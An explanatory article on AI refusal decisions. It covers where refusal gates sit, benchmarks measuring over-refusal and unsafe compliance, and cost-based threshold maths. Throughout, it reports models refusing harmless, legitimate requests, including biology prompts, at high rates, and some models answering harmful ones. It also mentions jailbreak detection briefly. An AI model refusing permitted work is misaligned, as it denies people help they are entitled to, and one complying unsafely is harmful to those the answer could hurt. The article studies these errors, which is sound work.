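# Why one-shot refusal decisions trade off so badly between safety and helpfulness

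## What a refusal decision is and how it can go wrong

A refusal decision is the step at which an AI chat system either answers a request or declines it. Companies build refusals into these systems because a model that can teach chemistry or computer security can also help someone do damage with them. The system can make two kinds of mistake at this step. It can refuse a harmless request, or it can provide something that its own safety rules forbid. Many systems decide only once, from the user's message alone, and can only answer fully or refuse. Needless refusals may result from this arrangement, or from the classifiers that make the decision or how strictly their operators set them.

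### How a chat model comes to refuse

The text that a user sends is the prompt. A language model answers it in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produces them one at a time. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026), a paper on reducing needless refusals, writes a single step like this:

$$y_n \sim P(y_n \mid x, y_{<n}) = \sigma\big(f(y_n \mid x, y_{<n})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<n}$ is the prefix, meaning the answer so far. The function $f$ gives every candidate token a raw score, and the softmax function $\sigma$ turns the scores into probabilities. A refusal has no special term in the formula. It is a sequence of ordinary tokens, and it appears when training has made its opening tokens likely after prompts like $x$. Since each token depends on the prefix, the first few words strongly affect the rest of the answer. For example, a set of instructions is unlikely to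 follow "I'm sorry, but I".

Before safety training, models mostly comply with harmful instructions. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested 330 such instructions on two base models, which had only learned to continue text. Llama-2-7B produced harmful output for 68.6% of them and Gemma-7B for 85.4%. The chat versions did so for 0% and 2.1%.

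Developers usually turn a base model into a chat model in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to imitate example answers, some of which decline harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes answers, a scoring model rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Much of what the model learns about refusing is how to begin an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to harmful instructions. When Qi and colleagues forced the base model to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful output fell from 68.6% to 2.1% without any safety training.

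A model's internal activity can reveal whether it will refuse before it starts its answer. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple linear readout to the internal activity of seven open models at the last token of the prompt. It predicted whether a refusal would follow with an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.996. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) That result is for greedy decoding, where the system always takes the most probable token. Systems can also draw tokens at random, and when the researchers turned the randomness far up, the models kept only 91.9% of their refusals on average. So a prompt can strongly dispose a model to refuse without guaranteeing that it will.

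Many operators add a guard model, a separate classifier that scores prompts or answers for harm but doesn't write replies to the user. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical family of guard models, which have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and are small compared with the chat models they protect.

### Where a gate can sit

A gate is any step, inside or outside the model, that decides whether an answer may start or continue. A guard model can act as a gate by screening the prompt before the chat model responds. The chat model's own opening words also act as a gate, for the reason just given. A streaming monitor, which is a guard model or a smaller probe that scores the answer as it is written, can stop it partway.

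Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for programmers who build on its Claude models, lists nearly the same three as they appear to the programmer: an error code when the input fails validation, an ordinary text reply in which the model declines, and a stop signal when a classifier intervenes during the answer. When the block happens also affects what users pay. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, users pay for whatever streamed before a block partway through an answer, but if the block comes before any output, the charge depends on the topic.

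One product can use several positions. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard that gives a verdict on the prompt, then scores the answer token by token, with a separate threshold (the score above which a gate blocks) for each stage. Separate thresholds make sense because the two stages check for different things. Under the policy in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, a prompt check flags requests that raise harmful topics or try to draw out unsafe answers, while an answer check flags text that delivers harmful information. A prompt can therefore be flagged even when its answer is harmless.

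An upfront gate decides once whether to refuse, based on the prompt, before any of the answer exists. A prompt classifier is an upfront gate. The model's own refusal is very nearly one too, because a readout at the last prompt token already gives much information about whether the model will refuse.

### A harmless request and a dual-use one

A programmer who wants to stop a running program asks, "How do I kill a Python process?" *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes a request like this in a test set of safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, and pairs it with an unsafe request about killing a person. Refusing the Python question is over-refusal, which means refusing a request that the system could have answered without harm. Helping with the unsafe request is unsafe compliance, which means giving an answer that the safety policy forbids. *Say No Too Often*,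 a survey by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), calls this second error under-refusal. Either error is easy to avoid if the other doesn't matter. For example, a model that refuses everything never complies unsafely, but Röttger and colleagues describe such a model as "perfectly harmless but also completely useless".

A careful reader can tell from the wording alone how to handle the Python question. Dual-use requests are harder because the answer has both legitimate and harmful uses, and the user's purpose is unclear. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model two versions of a question about the technical details of setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model fully answered the version in neutral engineering language but gave a one-line refusal to the blunter version, even though both asked for exactly the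 same information.

If the harm lies in the information, at least one of those two decisions was wrong. OpenAI's public summary of the work, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, notes that the person asking might be preparing a holiday fireworks display or building explosives, and the prompt doesn't show which.

Reasoning models such as o3 write out their reasoning before the visible answer, so in principle they can base the decision on more than the prompt. In the refused case, however, the model used its reasoning only to classify the request as probably disallowed under the policy.

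Some definitions of over-refusal leave such cases out. *Please refuse to answer me!* uses the term only for harmless queries that superficially resemble malicious ones, which includes the Python process example but not the fireworks one. The wider definition also counts a refused dual-use request whenever some version of the answer would have been safe. The choice of definition matters when judging an upfront gate, because a gate could pass every test like the Python example and still handle dual-use requests badly.

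### Early, binary and final

A one-shot decision is early, binary and final. Early means that the gate uses only the prompt, binary means that the only outcomes are a full answer and a refusal, and final means that nothing revises the decision afterwards. Existing systems have changed each of these properties while leaving others in place.

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) changes only when the model decides whether to refuse. It trains a model to sketch an intended answer, check the sketch for safety, and then reply. Given the question about killing a Python process, the model plans its answer, finds that it can share it, and lists the commands. The user sees only what comes after the check. The model can base its decision on the sketch as well as the prompt, but it still makes a single yes-or-no decision.

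Other systems add outcomes beyond answering and refusing. Yuan and colleagues describe how OpenAI's newer training teaches the model to choose among a direct answer, a limited high-level answer (a safe completion) and a refusal that points to alternatives. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it arranged for a less capable model to answer requests on certain topics if a classifier flags them. Neither change requires the system to wait before deciding, so it could still pick the middle option from the prompt alone and never revisit the choice.

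(Mixed outcomes also turn up by accident. Röttger and colleagues found Llama 2 first refusing to suggest ways of "killing time at the airport" and then suggesting some.)

*SentGuard* (2026) shows most clearly that a decision can be final without being early. It describes a monitor that checks answers sentence by sentence, and places this schedule between two extremes. A guard that runs after every token starts early, but none of its passes is final. A guard that runs once on the complete answer makes a single, final decision as late as possible.

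In the usual streaming setup, the monitor can stop an answer partway through, but nothing can reverse a decision to stop. Adding such a monitor behind an existing prompt filter can therefore add refusals but not remove any. Over-refusal falls only if the operator also relaxes the filter because there is now a later check.

Keeping the properties separate matters when interpreting an experiment or deciding which fix to pay for. Suppose a company replaces its prompt filter with a system that waits for a draft, offers partial answers and rechecks every sentence, and needless refusals drop by half. That result doesn't show which of the three changes helped, so the company may keep some that did nothing, even though each has a drawback. Waiting delays the answer, partial answers need new training and a new policy, and rechecking uses more computation on every answer.

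### Three candidate causes of over-refusal

A simple upfront gate blocks a prompt $x$ when its score $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Let $p(x)$ be the true share of harmful requests among all requests with exactly that wording. The gate can refuse harmless people for three different reasons.

The classifier may be weak, meaning that $s(x)$ is a poor guide to $p(x)$ even though the prompt contains enough information to tell the cases apart. Röttger and colleagues attributed over-refusal to what they called lexical overfitting, an excessive sensitivity to certain words. "Kill" is an obvious candidate. Pan, Tong and colleagues, in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, likewise trace over-refusal to the region around a model's safety boundary, where models struggle with subtle differences between prompts.

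*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) shows how training can create this weakness. Kim and Kim fine-tuned base models on the same 256 harmful requests and varied only the form of the example refusals. When the examples opened with a stock apology and then gave reasons, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of the safe prompts in XSTest. When the examples gave only the reasons, it answered 71%. Compliance with one set of harmful requests stayed at 2%, and with another it rose from 2% to 6%. So most of the gain came from better discrimination between safe and harmful requests, though a little of it may have come from a greater tendency to comply with any request. The test prompts were the same throughout, so a lack of information in them can't explain the refusals that disappeared.

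The threshold may be in the wrong place, so that the classifier ranks prompts sensibly but the operator blocks too far down the ranking. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a guard with a third label, "controversial", which an operator can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On one benchmark of English prompts, the 8-billion-parameter guard had an F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On another, it scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. Only the threshold changed between the modes, and neither setting suited both benchmarks.

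A strict threshold isn't necessarily a bad one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched the model, because misuse could be catastrophic. The blocked queries included a safety margin of requests that were very likely benign. Whether that was a mistake depends on how one weighs frustrating a biology student against a small chance of helping with a weapon.

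Finally, the prompt may contain too little information. Suppose a hundred people send the same sentence and five of them mean harm. A gate given only that sentence can't tell them apart. Refusing turns away ninety-five people who mean no harm, answering helps the five who do, and choosing at random does some of both. A better classifier would estimate the 5% more accurately but still couldn't identify the five. Anthropic describes a similar problem in biology: the researchers who developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, worked with toxic components of snake venom, and a malicious user can present a dangerous task as ordinary research.

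An upfront refusal decision lacks two pieces of information: what the answer will say, and who is asking and why. The content of the answer becomes clearer as the model writes, but the answer may never reveal who is asking or why, no matter how long the decision is delayed.

Real cases mix these causes. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules that define its biology classifier's scope and retrained the classifier on new data, and the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Part of the drop came from a less cautious boundary and part from the classifier getting better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, but the 85% figure doesn't separate the two. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. *RefusalBench* found in May 2026 that 19 leading models refused from 0.1% to 94.6% of the same biology research prompts.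 Because the prompts were identical, missing information can't explain the spread, though it might still limit how accurate even the best models can be.

Each cause calls for a different remedy. If the classifier is weak, better training on the same prompts should reduce both kinds of error. Moving the threshold reduces one kind but increases the other, so it is worth doing only if the old threshold was set by misjudging how harmful each kind is. If the prompt lacks the information needed to make the right decision, neither remedy will help much. The decision then has to draw on either the answer as it is generated or some evidence of who is asking, as in the trusted access schemes that Anthropic plans for biologists.

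## Measuring both kinds of error

Testing a refusal system requires two sets of prompts, harmless ones it should answer and harmful ones it should refuse. The share of harmless prompts it refuses is its false alarm rate, or over-refusal rate. The share of harmful prompts it refuses is its detection rate, and the share it answers is its miss rate.

Neither error rate means much alone, because a developer can bring either one to zero by making the model refuse everything or nothing. When Röttger and colleagues ran XSTest, the original Mistral-7B chat model fully refused 0.8% of the safe prompts and 23.5% of the unsafe ones, while GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and 97.5%. A comparison based only on over-refusal would therefore have favored Mistral-7B.

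### Youden's J

Youden's J combines the two rates by subtraction:

$$J = \text{detection rate} - \text{false alarm rate}$$

J is the share of harmful prompts a gate refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A perfect gate scores 1. Refusing everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, and refusing nothing scores 0 − 0 = 0. Among more realistic gates, a strict one that refuses 95% of harmful prompts and 30% of harmless ones scores 0.65, and a lenient one that refuses 85% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones scores 0.80.

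The lenient system has a higher J, but an operator might still be right to choose the strict one. J leaves out the base rate (the share of all requests that are harmful) and how bad each error is. Suppose 100 requests in 10,000 are harmful. The strict system answers 5 of them and refuses 2,970 harmless requests. The lenient system answers 15 and refuses 495. Choosing the strict system therefore prevents 10 misses but adds 2,475 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss does more than about 248 times the damage of a false alarm. That seems unlikely for tips on picking a lock but quite possible for help with a pathogen.

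Write $\pi$ for the base rate, $c_m$ for the cost of a miss and $c_f$ for the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost per request is

$$\pi\, c_m\,(1 - \text{detection rate}) + (1-\pi)\, c_f \,(\text{false alarm rate})$$

Ranking systems by J is guaranteed to give the same order as ranking them by this cost only if $\pi c_m = (1-\pi) c_f$. At a base rate of 1%, this condition holds only when a miss is exactly 99 times as bad as a false alarm. So an operator who picks a system by its J has assumed a particular ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, probably without noticing.

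### How the benchmarks get their prompts

Models refuse few ordinary prompts, so a random sample would reveal little about over-refusal. Benchmark builders instead look for harmless prompts that models are likely to refuse.

Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest's prompts by hand. The 250 safe prompts cover ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, historical events and violence in video games. To make the 200 unsafe prompts, they changed as few words of the safe ones as possible. They read every response and marked it as full compliance, full refusal or a mixture. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts with its original system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's text) and 14% without it. Either way, it didn't fully comply with any unsafe prompt. But XSTest's unsafe prompts are blatant, so removing the system prompt could make a model somewhat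 less safe without changing its score on them.

An, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models*, used a search program instead. It builds a prompt $q$ one token at a time and tries to maximise

$$\log P(q \mid \text{context}) + \beta \log P(\text{refusal} \mid q)$$

where $P$ is the target model's own probability. The first term keeps the prompt fluent and the second makes a refusal likely. If the weight $\beta$ is too large, the search often produces prompts that really are harmful, so the researchers limited it and then labelled the results by hand. Their dataset, PHTest, has 2,069 harmless prompts and 1,191 that they called controversial. To measure safety they used jailbreaks, which are harmful requests in disguise, because these are a harder test than XSTest's plain ones.

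PHTest detected a drop in over-refusal that XSTest had missed. On XSTest, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet over-refused about as often as the older Claude 2.1. On PHTest's harmless prompts, the refusal rate fell from 70% for Claude 2.1 to 44% for Haiku and 34% for Sonnet.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the whole process in *OR-Bench* to reach a much larger scale. They had Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 toxic requests in each of ten categories, such as violence, privacy and deception. Mixtral then rewrote each request into five borderline versions that should be harmless. For example, "How can I break into a house?" became a question from someone who has lost their keys. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe, and about 80,000 prompts remained. The benchmark also includes a hard subset of roughly 1,000 prompts that at least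 three large models had refused, and 600 toxic prompts for measuring how often models answer requests they should refuse.

OverBench tailors its prompts to each model. To build it, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, trained a small classifier to predict which prompts a given model would refuse. They then identified the words that drove each prediction and had GPT-4o-mini write harmless prompts around them. Repeating this for 25 models gave 450,000 prompts. Because OverBench measures only over-refusal, a model with no safeguards would get an excellent score, so it also needs a separate set of harmful prompts.

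### What OR-Bench found

Cui and colleagues tested 32 models from 8 families. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are out of date, but they still show how the two kinds of error are related. The researchers ranked the models by how many toxic prompts they refused and again by how many harmless prompts they refused. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical order, so models that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

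The table gives Cui and colleagues' rates for seven of the models. The J values follow by subtraction.

| Model | Toxic prompts answered | Harmless refused, hard subset | Harmless refused, full set | J, hard subset | J, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 52.9% | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.9% | 91.0% | 9.0% | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.3% | 96.0% | 13.9% | 0.04 | 0.86 |
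| Llama 3 70B | 21.3% | 37.7% | 2.2% | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | 5.3% | 57.4% | 34.7% | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 37.9% | 12.7% | 0.9% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Mistral Large | 27.2% | 9.7% | 1.4% | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The choice of harmless prompts changes the ranking considerably. Claude 3 Opus is the best of the seven models on the full set but barely better than chance on the hard subset. This happens because the hard subset consists of prompts that large models had already refused, and Claude 3 Opus was one of the models used to select them. Cui and colleagues warn that the subset exaggerates over-refusal. Mixtral wrote all of the full set to provoke refusals, so a refusal rate of 9% there doesn't mean that 9% of ordinary users were refused.

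OpenAI made GPT-3.5 Turbo less strict between the two versions, which mostly exchanged one error for the other. Refusals of the hard harmless prompts fell by 45 percentage points, but answers to toxic prompts rose by 33, and J on the full set hardly changed.

Some models didn't fit the pattern. Claude 3 Sonnet refused 94.4% of the hard harmless prompts and answered 0.3% of the toxic ones. Its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 43.8% and answered 3.0%. False alarms fell sharply while misses rose slightly, which suggests that the newer model was better at telling harmless prompts from toxic ones. So the correlation of 0.89 reflects how developers had built their models up to 2024, and doesn't prove that a safer model must be that much less helpful.

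The same instruction can also produce a much worse trade-off in one model than in another. When Cui and colleagues added a system prompt asking for safe and helpful answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on toxic prompts and about 55 points on harmless ones. Mistral Large's rose by about 20 points on toxic prompts and only about 10 points on harmless ones.

### Over-refusal rates in 2026

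On general sensitive topics, leading models now seem to refuse few harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests" on these topics. It also reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, which may be a side effect of the low over-refusal. Anthropic reports that the earlier Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. However, in tests of cybersecurity requests to its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more.

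These are a company's descriptions of its own tests, and they can't be converted into OR-Bench percentages. They also leave out part of what users experience. Anthropic ran the September test on Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is available only to vetted users. The public gets Fable 5.1, the same model behind stricter classifiers, which Anthropic expects to keep blocking some harmless uses. These classifiers make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more often than Opus 5's. A model with a very low over-refusal rate can therefore be part of a product that refuses noticeably more.

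How much more is hard to estimate. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Fable 5's classifiers might trigger on about 5% of a user's ordinary queries. This is a rough guess at how often they trigger, and it would equal the false alarm rate only if all the ordinary queries were harmless.

Better data exist for biology in *RefusalBench*, by Weidener and colleagues at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence. It consists of 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ only in the target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or one from a toxin or an organism under the strictest controls. In May 2026, the researchers gave each prompt to 19 models five times, and three other models classified the answers by majority vote. A separate set of 15 openly harmful requests checks whether a model refuses anything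 at all.

Thirteen of the 19 models refused 6% or fewer of the prompts about ordinary human proteins, but most of these were permissive overall. Only two, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also refused at least 95% of the openly harmful prompts. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 refused about 1% of the harmful prompts. At the other extreme, Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the ordinary protein prompts and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%.

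Over-refusal in this field hasn't fallen steadily. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of the ordinary protein prompts, and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. Both refused every prompt in the most dangerous tier, so the extra caution blocked no additional prompts there. The *RefusalBench* leaderboard lists Opus 4.8 at 57%, from a May 29 test in which two of the three judge models had been replaced. These results all predate Anthropic's August retraining of its biology classifier.

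The figures describe Anthropic's whole service, not just the model. The stated reason for nearly all the refusals was a safety policy, and a content filter produced every refusal on the openly harmful prompts. Whether a refusal comes from the model or the filter makes no difference to a biologist, but it matters a great deal to an engineer deciding which of the two to retrain.

Over-refusal has dropped sharply since 2023 on everyday topics that only sound dangerous. But in fields where companies fear catastrophic misuse, some leading systems were still refusing a third or more of plainly legitimate prompts in May 2026.

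### Deciding what counts as a refusal

Each of these rates depends on a person or program deciding whether a response is a refusal. The simplest method looks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", but it fails in predictable ways. For example, when Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-4 how to dispose of a dead hamster, it began by saying it was sorry to hear about the hamster, so the phrase matcher counted the response as a refusal.

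A judge model (a language model that classifies the responses) avoids that mistake but makes others. For Llama 2 with its system prompt, human readers found full or partial refusals in 59.6% of the safe cases, phrase matching in 48.4%, and GPT-4 in 36%. GPT-4's figure was lower mostly because it missed partial refusals. It also declined to classify 11 of Mistral-7B's most dangerous answers because of its own safety training. All three methods ranked the models similarly, so the rankings are safer to use than the exact rates.

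Later comparisons show smaller gaps. Cui and colleagues found phrase matching and GPT-4 within 0.2 percentage points of each other for Claude 3 Opus, but 5.5 points apart for one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Pu and colleagues checked 500 of their automatic labels by hand and found that 94% of the responses labelled as refusals were refusals, and that 91% of all refusals had been labelled correctly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page still uses phrase matching, scoring 26 models with a fixed list of phrases.

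Partial answers are harder to classify, because neither "refused" nor "answered" describes them well. Cui and colleagues call refusal "a false binary". Across all 19 models in *RefusalBench*, 31.5% of responses were refusals or had no useful content, and a further 15.8% dealt with the task but left out something substantial. Counting those partial answers as refusals raises the total to 47.3%. Whether they should count depends on what was missing. Leaving out one hazardous step may be exactly right, but leaving out the part the researcher needed is over-refusal.

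### Old test sets and disputed labels

A public test set becomes less useful once developers can train on it, and models may improve enough to pass it anyway. According to Cui and colleagues, Llama 3 70B could already answer nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts properly by 2024. Researchers still use the old sets. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026) measures over-refusal as an average over 214 XSTest prompts and 962 hand-filtered prompts from OR-Bench. A good score on such a test can show at most that a model no longer makes the mistakes models made in 2023 and 2024.

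Generating new prompts for each model, as Pu and colleagues do, keeps the test difficult but makes the results harder to compare. If each model faces prompts designed around its own weaknesses, the refusal rates don't measure the same thing. Pu and colleagues address this by pooling the prompts and running every model on the whole collection, but the pool will also become outdated unless they keep adding to it.

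Wrong labels matter more as models improve. Cui and colleagues estimated that their three-model vote labels 16% of toxic prompts as safe. If 10% of the rewritten prompts were toxic before the vote, a share they think is too high, about 1.8% of the final "harmless" set would still be toxic. On that estimate, a model that refused every toxic prompt and nothing else would get an over-refusal rate of 1.8%. The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.9%, and it answered 37.9% of openly toxic prompts. Below about 2%, a lower score on the full set might mean only that a model is answering more toxic prompts.

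People don't agree on the labels either. In a trial with 100 prompts, three hired workers agreed with one another only 43% of the time. Two experts who checked the hard subset flagged 38 of its 1,319 prompts, though Cui and colleagues later judged most of them safe. Cui and colleagues had also rejected Claude 3 Opus as a voter because it agreed with Llama 3 70B on only 56% of prompts, which they considered too conservative. That may have been a sensible choice, but it means that the "harmless" label in OR-Bench partly depends on which models were chosen to vote.

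Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of three models whose votes certified OR-Bench's prompts as safe, yet it refused 88% of the hard subset when asked to answer them. That figure is inflated, because the other two voters could have outvoted it on some prompts and its refusals helped to select the subset. Still, An and colleagues also found that asking a model whether a prompt is harmful often matched human judgement better than checking whether the model refuses it. This suggests that models sometimes refuse requests that they can tell from the prompt are fine, in which case missing information can't be the cause.

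### When the prompt doesn't settle the label

All these benchmarks label the prompt, which assumes that the prompt alone determines whether refusing is right. An and colleagues accept that it sometimes doesn't, and give the example of a request that could come from someone improving office productivity or from someone writing malware. They put such cases, along with topics on which people disagree about what is harmful, in a controversial group that makes up 37% of PHTest. They regard refusing a harmless prompt as a bug and refusing a controversial one as a developer's choice. Marshall and colleagues (2026) also use more than two labels in BioTIER, a benchmark that sorts biological content into three levels of risk.

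RefusalBench shows how much Youden's J can depend on the prompts used for the detection rate. The paper uses the most dangerous of the three tiers, while the leaderboard uses the 15 openly harmful prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17% of the most dangerous tier, 96% of the openly harmful prompts and 3.8% of the ordinary ones, so its J is about 0.13 by the paper's method and 0.92 on the leaderboard. GPT-5.4 Mini's J drops from about 0.38 by the paper's method to 0.06 on the leaderboard.

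The leaderboard's version is easier to defend. Prompts in the dangerous tier still have a legitimate research purpose. One asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which could be the first step towards an antidote. Under the paper's method, refusing that request raises a model's score. A company might still refuse it because it can't see who is asking, but then the benchmark measures agreement with a cautious policy rather than the ability to recognise harm.

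Cui and colleagues ran into the same limit while building OR-Bench. Their voting models sometimes flagged a prompt as toxic because of a single word, such as "illegal" in a question about which stock trading methods are against the law. The researchers therefore had a model without safety training answer the flagged prompts, and the voting models judged the answers instead. If an answer was safe, the prompt went into the harmless set. The researchers needed the answers to label these prompts, but an upfront gate has to decide before there is an answer.

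## Setting the threshold for a single check

An upfront check can't determine with certainty whether a request is harmful, so the decision to refuse has to depend on the probability $p$ that it is. How high $p$ must be before refusing makes sense depends on how bad it is to answer a harmful request and how bad it is to refuse a harmless one.

### The cost rule

As before, $c_f$ is the cost of a false alarm and $c_m$ the cost of a miss. Refusing does damage only if the request was harmless, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,c_f$. Answering does damage only if the request was harmful, so its expected cost is $p\,c_m$. Refusing is cheaper when $(1-p)\,c_f < p\,c_m$, which rearranges to

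$$p > \frac{c_f}{c_f + c_m}$$

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 4.8%. In the earlier example, a hundred people send the same sentence and five of them mean harm. If a false alarm counts as one unit of loss, refusing everyone leads to a loss of 95 units and answering everyone leads to a loss of 100, so the gate should refuse. If a miss were only ten times as bad, answering everyone would lead to a loss of 50 units, and the gate should answer.

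A gate can therefore be right to refuse people who are very probably harmless. Similarly, Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can be rational to turn down a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate.

Elkan's general version of the rule can also assign losses to correct decisions, so the threshold depends on the difference in loss between answering and refusing. For a harmful request, $c_m$ is the harm that would follow from answering minus the harm that would follow from refusing. If the user can find the same instructions in a library, that difference is small, even if the topic sounds alarming.

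The ratio varies so much between topics that a single threshold is unlikely to suit them all. For help with a pathogen, an operator might consider a miss 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the cut-off at a 0.01% chance of harm. If one request in 1,000 on that topic is harmful, the average request has a 0.1% chance of harm, ten times the cut-off. The gate should refuse unless something in the prompt makes harm much less likely than usual. Arithmetic like this could justify a near-total block on a topic, such as the one Anthropic placed on biology when it launched Fable 5.

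### The best gate for a given budget

Many operators would struggle to say whether answering a harmful prompt is 200 or 2,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. They may find it easier to set a limit, such as refusing no more than 1% of harmless prompts, and then catch as many harmful ones as possible within that limit.

The ROC curve plots a classifier's detection rate against its false alarm rate at every threshold, which shows what the classifier can achieve at each budget. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the gate blocks nothing, to the top right, where it is so low that the gate blocks everything. Random guessing gives the diagonal between these corners. The AUROC is the area under the curve.

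In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out which test detects the most for a given false alarm rate. Applied to a gate, their method is to calculate a likelihood ratio for each prompt $x$,

$$L(x) = \frac{P(x \mid \text{harmful})}{P(x \mid \text{harmless})}$$

and block the prompts whose ratio exceeds some constant. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, apply to guard models, no other test with the same false alarm rate has a higher detection rate.

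Blocking a prompt raises the false alarm rate in proportion to how often harmless users send it, and raises the detection rate in proportion to how often harmful users send it. $L(x)$ is the detection gained per unit of false alarms, so the gate should block the prompts with the highest $L(x)$ first and stop when the false alarm rate reaches the allowed limit.

The cost rule leads to the same ranking. By Bayes' rule, with $\pi$ as the base rate,

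$$\frac{p}{1-p} = L(x) \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

so a prompt with a higher likelihood ratio always has a higher probability of harm. The cost rule and the lemma differ only in how far down the ranking to block.

Because $L(x)$ depends only on the prompt, the lemma also implies that no upfront gate that reads only the prompt can have an ROC curve above the one that the true ratios produce.

### What separation buys

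Suppose a classifier's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for harmless prompts and $d$ for harmful ones. The value of $d$ measures how well the classifier separates the two groups. To catch 95% of harmful prompts, the operator must set the threshold at $d - 1.645$. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless scores above that threshold, $1 - \Phi(d - 1.645)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

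The table gives the results for three values of $d$ when one prompt in 1,000 is harmful. The last column shows how many times worse a miss must be than a false alarm for this threshold to minimise expected loss.

| Separation $d$ | AUROC | False alarm rate at 95% detection | Harmless prompts refused per harmful one caught | Cost ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 36% | 380 | 3,600 |
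| 3 | 0.98 | 8.8% | 92 | 1,500 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.9% | 10 | 240 |

Despite its high AUROC of 0.92, the gate here refuses more than a third of harmless prompts. Out of 100,000 prompts, 100 are harmful, and the gate catches 95 of them. It also refuses about 36,100 of the 99,900 harmless prompts, or 380 for every harmful prompt it catches.

The operator can refuse fewer harmless prompts by raising the threshold, but will then miss more harmful ones. With a cost ratio of 20 and $d = 2$, the best threshold refuses 156 harmless prompts out of the 100,000 but catches only 17 of the 100 harmful ones. At $d = 4$ and the same cost ratio, the best threshold refuses about 145 harmless prompts and catches 85 harmful ones, five times as many. That improvement requires a better classifier or better evidence, because moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other.

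Detection on real scores can be worse than this model predicts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal activity. On one family of jailbreaks, a detector had an AUROC of 0.942 but caught only 11.4% of the attacks at a false alarm rate of about 5%. Normal distributions with the same AUROC would have given over 70%. The attack scores lay in a narrow band just below the threshold, so lowering it until the false alarm rate reached 7.6% caught every attack. An operator therefore needs to know the ROC curve near the intended threshold, which the AUROC doesn't show.

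### Chow's option of not deciding

Instead of answering or refusing straight away, a gate could pass the case to a human reviewer or a slower classifier, or ask the user a question. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for classifiers that may decline to classify. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* describes a version of this rule that assigns a loss to abstaining. The classifier abstains whenever the expected loss from deciding exceeds the loss from abstaining.

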